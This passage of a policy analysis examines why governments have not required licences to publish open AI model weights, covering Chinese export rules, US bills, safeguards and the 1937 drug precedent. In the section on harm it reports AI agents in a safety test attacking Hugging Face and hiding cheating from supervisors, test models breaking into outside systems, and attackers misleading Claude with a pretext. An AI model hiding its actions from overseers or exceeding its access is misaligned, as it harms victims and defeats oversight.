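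China also supports the explanation, but as a case where the legal authority already existed. Its export catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and existing regulations on technology exports, as Akin notes, so two ministries could propose a licence for weights without asking a legislature for new powers. In India, the effects of weak legal authority and opposition are hard to separate, because a ministry with a firm statute might have waited out the same complaints.

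Lack of authority explains the EU case least well. The EU had the legal power to regulate products across 27 countries and a large majority in the Parliament. It could have required approval for the largest models but never proposed doing so. Authority may be necessary for a licensing regime, but it was not sufficient in the EU.

### Weaker laws that took its place

A legislature can relieve pressure to act by passing something less demanding than a licensing regime. California is the clearest example. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

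The SB 1047 case shows only that a mild law can replace a stricter one, because the bill did not propose a licence. The EU case shows even less, because there was no demand for licensing there that the final Act could have met with milder rules.

Other states took the same approach. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote and which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also puts safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Both laws set out what developers must do and disclose, and the state checks compliance and penalises violations. Neither requires prior approval, so an open-weight developer that has done the required work can release its model without waiting for anyone to agree with its safety conclusions.

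Such laws suit the kind of public demand politicians face. Gold reports that in September 2025 Gallup found 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. These respondents might have had in mind a licence, a published safety plan or a privacy law. A legislator can satisfy much of that demand with the least controversial of these, without setting up an agency able to judge the models.

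The US Senate fits this explanation worst. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal and Romney's both failed, even though Congress passed no milder law on frontier models that could have drawn support away from them. State laws cannot explain the failures either, because SB 53 came nine months after Romney's bill had lapsed.

Weaker laws may also make licensing more likely, because they give officials safety reports, staff and a list of the companies concerned, all of which a licensing authority would need. According to NDTV Profit, Wiener won a House seat in November 2026 with help from Public First, which suggests that the demand persisted, at least among its supporters.

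### Closed models went unlicensed too

None of the Western governments enacted a statutory licence for releasing closed models either. The table does not show this, and it is a difficulty for all five explanations. The AI Act does not require approval for a closed model offered through a chatbot, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers of closed models to get permission before release. The Senate proposals covered both closed and open models, and they failed.

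OpenAI and Anthropic could also release closed models without a licence. Arguments specific to open weights, such as research, small developers' costs and Chinese downloads, therefore cannot fully explain why no government required a licence for open-weight models.

One way to separate the questions is to write the probability of a licence for open weights as

P(licence covers open weights) = P(some licence exists) × P(it covers open weights, given that it exists).

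Arguments about openness mostly affect the second factor. In the Western cases the first factor was already close to zero, so even a government convinced that open models were more dangerous than closed ones would have had no general licensing system to add them to. It could have required licences only for open-weight models, but it would have been odd to start there while the leading closed models were unregulated.

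The explanations that hold up best apply to both open and closed models, since closed models were not licensed either. American agencies lack clear power to approve either kind, and weaker laws were an appealing alternative for both. Opposition partly applies to both, because OpenAI fought SB 1047 although it sold mainly closed models. Marginal risk, meaning the risk that openness adds beyond that of closed models, cannot explain why closed models were not licensed.

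Two further reasons apply to both kinds. The first is that governments often create a licensing authority only after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The second, which they also warn about, is that agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. A general dislike of prior approval cannot explain the absence of an AI licence, because the United States approves drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors before use.

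The Trump administration's actions in the summer of 2026 give some idea of the second factor. It held back closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not known to have tried to stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 or any American company from publishing weights.

Biden's officials had made the same distinction in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Two administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy thus both left open weights out of their strictest controls. This suggests that if the United States had adopted a general licensing requirement in these years, it might well have exempted open models.

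The Biden and Trump administrations probably had different reasons for not licensing open-weight models, since Biden's officials largely followed existing export law and Trump's wanted to promote American open models. Both also faced the practical problem that nobody can recall published weights.

The closed models that officials restricted were American and among the strongest in the world, whereas the best open models were mostly Chinese and somewhat weaker, so some of the difference in treatment may come from nationality or ability instead of openness. Anthropic's case is especially hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that the Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and officials may have treated it more harshly than they would have treated another developer. The request to OpenAI is better evidence because no similar dispute with that company is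 known. The best test would be an American company preparing to publish the weights of a model as capable at hacking as Mythos, but none was known to have tried by early December 2026.

In China, openness has nearly the opposite effect on paper, because the draft would require an export licence for publishing a large model's weights but not for serving foreigners through an app. China was also the only government in the table that already had something like prior approval for closed models, through its filing system for chatbots, and the only one that proposed a licence for open weights. The formula would lead us to expect this, but with a single case it could be a coincidence.

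Some Chinese developers became more cautious before any licence requirement took effect. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Alibaba withheld the weights even though the draft gave companies a reason to hurry out large releases. It may have done so only because it wanted to sell access to its best model. But if the draft influenced the decision, Beijing was able to affect a release with only a consultation notice because Alibaba depends on the government in many other ways.

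## What might bring licensing proposals back

In December 2026 Congress had several pending bills that would give the government power over AI releases, and Democrats had just won both houses. That would probably not be enough to bring about licensing for open-weight models. Licensing would become more likely if an open model caused serious harm, if open models gained abilities that governments already restrict in closed ones, or if China stopped its own developers from publishing model weights. Safeguards that survive fine-tuning might also make licensing more likely, as might a change of political control in Washington.

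### Harm traced to an open model

The best-known attacks using AI in 2025 and 2026 involved closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they were testing a client's defences, and Anthropic estimated the model did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic found the campaign in its own records, closed the accounts and warned the victims. No binding rule on AI models seems to have followed.

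The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside a safety test. More than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and they tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar incidents at other companies. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations from test environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a set-up error gave it internet access. As far as is known, none of these break-ins began with weights an outsider had downloaded.

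Politicians responded to the Hugging Face attack. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. But the White House had already told companies on 4 August, weeks after the attack, that its review would leave out open models. Hugging Face had also used an open Chinese model in its defence, so the most famous AI attack of the year was a better example for opponents of licensing than for supporters.

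Documented attacks with open models are harder to interpret. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder model to generate commands to run on an infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached the model through an online service, so a provider could have cut it off. Attackers also used DeepSeek's models in the South Korean bank break-ins and in the 14-country campaign that CrowdStrike reported, but the marginal risk is unknown in both cases.

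Even harm that is clearly traced to open models can lead to a law much narrower than a licence. The clearest such harm is the sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures that people make with image generators. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and the British government proposed to outlaw AI tools designed for making sexual images of children. Such laws punish what someone does with a model, or ban a model built for a crime, but developers can still publish general-purpose weights without government approval.

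Open models may also do damage that nobody traces to them. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers had sent every request through its servers. A criminal who runs a downloaded model sends the developer nothing, so investigators depend on finding traces on the victim's or the criminal's computers. For this reason, closed models are probably over-represented among the known cases. An official investigation or criminal trial would be a sign that this condition was being met if it named a downloaded model and explained what the attacker could not have done without it.

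### What the laboratory trial can rule out

Licensing would probably attract the most support as a defence against biological weapons, though the evidence there is still limited. In the 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues, the result for the core laboratory tasks depended on about four novices who succeeded with language models and five who succeeded with only the internet.

The trial was so small that, by a standard approximation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models raised the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 22%. It would probably not have detected a doubling on this measure. The result may also not hold for other people or newer models. A trained biologist with a year and an open model from late 2026 might do much better, or might not need a model at all.

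A larger trial could revive licensing proposals without a disaster. Researchers could give one group a current open model with its safeguards removed, another a closed model as sold, and a third only the internet. If the first group did clearly better than the others, that would be the most direct evidence of marginal risk so far, though a clear null result would help opponents of licensing just as much.

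### The elixir of 1937

American drug law is a useful precedent because, soon after a disaster, Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them. The disaster was only part of the reason. In the autumn of 1937 S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested whether the mixture was safe, and no federal law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

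Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. It could act that fast partly because the cause of the deaths was beyond dispute. Chemists found the poison in the bottles, and doctors could match deaths to prescriptions. Congress also already had a bill, since reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933, and they strengthened its provisions on new drugs after the deaths. The FDA already had chemists and inspectors, most of whom went out to find the remaining elixir.

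The 1938 rule resembled a notification duty with a waiting period. A company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the government objected. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries. The 1938 rule was already a licence by the definition used here, because the company had to wait and the government could refuse.

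The precedent helps to show what AI policy had and lacked in late 2026, though one case cannot prove that a disaster, clear attribution, a drafted bill and a capable agency are all necessary. Several bills had been drafted. The Commerce Department had a centre that could test models, but no law let it refuse one. Attribution was the weakest part, for the reasons already given. The FDA recovered most of the elixir by following sales records from the factory to pharmacies and patients. An agency could not recover weights that way, so a disaster caused by an open model might continue long after everyone knew the cause.

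### Open models with restricted abilities

In June 2026, officials restricted two of Anthropic's closed models because of their hacking abilities. By September, an American developer had told Congress that Zhipu's newest open model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. This nearly meets the second condition, but Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview voluntarily, and the government's restrictions applied to later models. The comparison also came from an unnamed competitor.

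The administration had not become stricter with open-weight models as they grew more capable. Some officials considered restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, but the August review still left open models out. If officials think a restriction would only push users towards foreign models, a stronger foreign model gives them another reason not to impose one.

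Two of the main bills in Congress would not have covered the open models that caused the most concern. Both apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 2026 had used more than about a fifth of that. Under the House bill, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, and under the Senate bill, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

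A British or American government laboratory could show that the condition had been met by publishing a test in which a model anyone can download performed the same tasks as well as a closed model that a government had restricted. It would be a stronger sign if the White House added open models to its review.

### A refusal in Beijing

China's draft export catalogue would require a licence for the first release of the country's largest open models, but the ministry has promised near-automatic approval. The first refusal of a licence would matter more for American policy than the catalogue's adoption.

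The competition argument against an American licence was that users would switch to an equally good Chinese model. If Beijing stopped new releases, an American licence could achieve more the longer the halt lasted, as American models improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task is 10% with the best Chinese open model and 12% with a forthcoming American one. Refusing the American release would prevent a rise of two percentage points. If the Chinese figure stayed at 10% and a later American model would give the novice a 20% chance, refusing that model would prevent a rise of ten points.

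A Chinese refusal would also give American companies a reason to publish more. Uren (2026) argues in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American firms will keep turning to Chinese models while they lack a good domestic alternative. If the supply from China stopped, those firms would want American weights more, and the companies that signed Nvidia's letter could compete to meet that demand. The Manhattan Institute expects regular American releases to lower prices, because many hosting companies could compete to offer the same model. A Chinese licence could therefore strengthen both the safety case for an American licence and the commercial case against it.

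Beijing might also refuse permission to publish a model's weights for reasons that Washington would not want to copy, such as keeping its best technology for partners. A refusal citing the danger of misuse would be a better basis for talks on a common rule. Either way, the sign would be a large Chinese model whose developer applied to publish it and was refused. Alibaba's decision in November to keep its latest flagship model's weights private does not qualify, because no official refusal is known.

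### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Safeguards that are hard to remove from open models might win over some opponents of licensing. If every safeguard can be removed easily, a licensing authority can only allow everything a dangerous model can do or keep the model from the public. With lasting safeguards, the authority could instead tell the developer to add them and reapply, and a licence would look more like a safety standard than a ban.

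A safeguard does not have to be unbreakable for this. Let R be what it costs an attacker to restore a dangerous ability in the open model, and S what it costs to get the same ability in the cheapest other way, such as training a different model or hiring an expert. A rational attacker gains nothing from the open model if

R ≥ S.

For hacking, R seems very low. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars. For biology, filtering the training data looks more promising, since in some research it withstood malicious fine-tuning far better than other defences. The method suits biology better because a model can be useful without detailed information on how to make a virus more dangerous, but can hardly be good at programming without information on how software fails.

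Some companies put safeguards around the model instead. Uren reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats a model's outputs as untrusted, checks that the files have not changed and uses overlapping guardrails. These measures protect DoorDash, which wants to keep them in place, but they would not protect anyone from an attacker, who would run the same model without them.

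Lasting safeguards would also weaken the case for a licence. If developers could make open models safe at little cost, a law might just require the safeguard and punish developers who left it out. The case for a licence would then rest on whether developers could be trusted to test their own work. The Manhattan Institute thinks a narrow range of American models is already strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. To show that the range was widening, independent testers would have to try and fail to restore an ability removed from a model, then publish the result with their budget in money and computing time.

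### The bills before Congress

The four main proposals differ in how close they come to a licence.

| Proposal | Covers publishing weights? | Permission before release? | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Yes, expressly | No, but the developer must join a testing programme | No known vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, by its definition of "deploy" | No, but the government could issue emergency orders | A sponsor was rewriting it |
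| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unknown | Unclear, but the government could block some releases | No known public text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Probably | Yes, by press accounts | In committee |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, succeeds their 2023 framework and is more explicit about open models. It defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over their models' weights, code and training data on request. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

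No model could fail, because the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse. The developer would get a report on the risks and could publish the weights the next day, however bad the report was. The bill could still delay a release, because it does not specify whether a developer "participates" by signing up or only by finishing the tests, and it sets no deadline for the tests. It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer, so a company that fine-tuned a downloaded model might have to participate too.

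Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends "licensing requirements" along with standards and certification. Hawley and Blumenthal had made licensing the first item of their framework, but their bill leaves it to recommendations at the end of a study. Like NTIA's plan, the bill puts evidence collection first, but it would require developers to supply the evidence.

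### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who opened the 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the sponsors. Most of the bill requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes posting its weights. A company that first offered a model online and later published its weights would probably need a new risk report for the weights. No waiting period would apply, because the company could publish the report and the weights together, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

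The emergency orders would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

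The FRONTIER Act's test for risk resembles the one in Romney's bill. It excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the baseline is again close to P(web). But for weapons, the bill also requires that the model's help be "not publicly available". An open developer could argue that help from a rival's downloadable model is publicly available, which would add P(old), the existing open models, to the baseline. A court might have to decide, and its ruling could determine whether the government could stop only the first open model with a dangerous ability or the second as well.

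These orders would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use a letter like the one to Anthropic on that ground, although they might cite another. The limits might not satisfy the First Amendment. Until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the power itself was unconstitutional. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build speech protections into any licence. If courts decided that weights are speech, developers would have an obvious reason to challenge the 45 days without ordinary review.

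### An order to stop, and the copies that remain

Suppose the Secretary finds that a model can help an amateur make a chemical weapon. If the model is closed, the developer cuts off every customer's access within hours. Anthropic did nearly this in June 2026, when it disabled two models for everyone.

If the developer published the weights a month before the order, it can delete its own copy and stop offering the download. Hugging Face would probably do the same, because the FRONTIER Act binds anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. A student in Brazil who downloaded the files in the first week has no such connection to the developer and could keep them without violating the order.

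The drafters tried to cover modified copies by applying an order to any version that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained in large part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading the order by relabelling a banned model. But a separate clause lists the people who must obey the order, and a stranger who fine-tuned the weights independently would have a covered model without being bound by it.

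The same order could be very effective a day before publication, when only the developer has the weights, but the Secretary would have to know about the risk in time. Only developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI would have to let outside verifiers inspect their models and records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, a smaller company could therefore train a covered model and publish it before any verifier had seen it. A licensing regime would keep the weights private until the government approved their release.

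### The Senate draft and the superintelligence ban

The Senate draft would let the government block "certain models judged unsafe", according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

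These accounts included none of the details that matter for open weights. A power to block releases amounts to a licence requirement if developers must wait for a decision before releasing a model; otherwise, it works like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies with the most advanced models, and all three mainly sell closed models, so the negotiators may not have had open weights in mind. The draft is still important because two senior Republicans were willing to discuss blocking releases at all, three months after Trump's order had specified that it should not be read as authorising a licence.

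The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the fullest licensing proposal since Romney's framework. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September. They unveiled it on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields, and pause work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Companies would then need authorisation to "develop or distribute" covered models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

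Publishing weights is a way of distributing a model, so on this account the bill passes all three tests. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights. The new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system or make it inoperative, but like a FRONTIER order, this would fail for downloaded copies. Requiring approval before distribution would avoid this problem. The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of companies.

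Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. They first described AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill, the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds people across most domains. The first wording might have covered models already on sale. Even the second would ban so much that moderate members could support licensing and still vote against the bill.

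Members of Congress also planned narrower bills that could affect open weights. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If a downloaded copy counted as the developer's system, the bill would rule out open release, a problem California's legislators fixed in SB 1047. Senator Mark Warner proposed banning software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on the wording, the ban could make it illegal to distribute a version of an open model with its refusals trained away, though the original developer could still publish.

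### The Congress of 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will choose which bills get hearings and votes, a power that supporters of licensing could not count on in 2023 or 2024. They will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

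President Trump's veto is the larger obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Based on the seats counted by 1 December, Democrats would need votes from up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump's term runs until January 2029. His National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours (The Straits Times). But Trump might sign a bill that his own party's senators had helped to write, particularly if it also overrode state laws, as many AI companies want.

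The election gave Democrats no clear mandate to license models. Crowell & Moring reports that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills. Democrats also disagree about AI regulation. Scott Wiener will take the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed his SB 1047, and his stated agenda relies on fines and independently verified safety standards.

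The parties may cooperate more easily on measures weaker than licensing. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members and three chairmen, two Democrats and one Republican. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes would require developers to wait for permission.

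Trahan's rewrite could matter more to the states. A June draft of the bill would have overridden state laws on developing models for three years, Semafor reported. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets no time limit on the override, and it bars states from requiring developers to obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. That clause would probably prevent a state from passing its own licensing law. Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which could leave room for a state licence. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

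OpenAI now also supports compulsory checks. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for binding national rules, including "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Such a gate would be a licence if a public authority ran it and models that failed could not be released. It would cover open-weight models unless Congress exempted them.

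Such a gate would be a poor test for an open model. A model that never deceives its developer could still help a criminal who had fine-tuned it, and a model that passed could behave quite differently after strangers modified it. Congress would have to add a test of what a hostile user could do with the weights. Closed developers would not face that test in the same form, so open developers would again accuse their competitors of having written the rules. Stanciuc observes that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

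OpenAI's support weakens the claim that industry will block any compulsory check, but the companies behind Nvidia's July letter opposed "premature restrictions" on open models. A Congress that wanted a quick success could satisfy both groups by requiring evaluations only for closed models, the same models covered by the White House's voluntary review. The change of control in Congress would start to affect open-weight models if a committee voted for a bill that named them, made developers wait for an official decision, and set a threshold low enough to include the strongest models people can already download.
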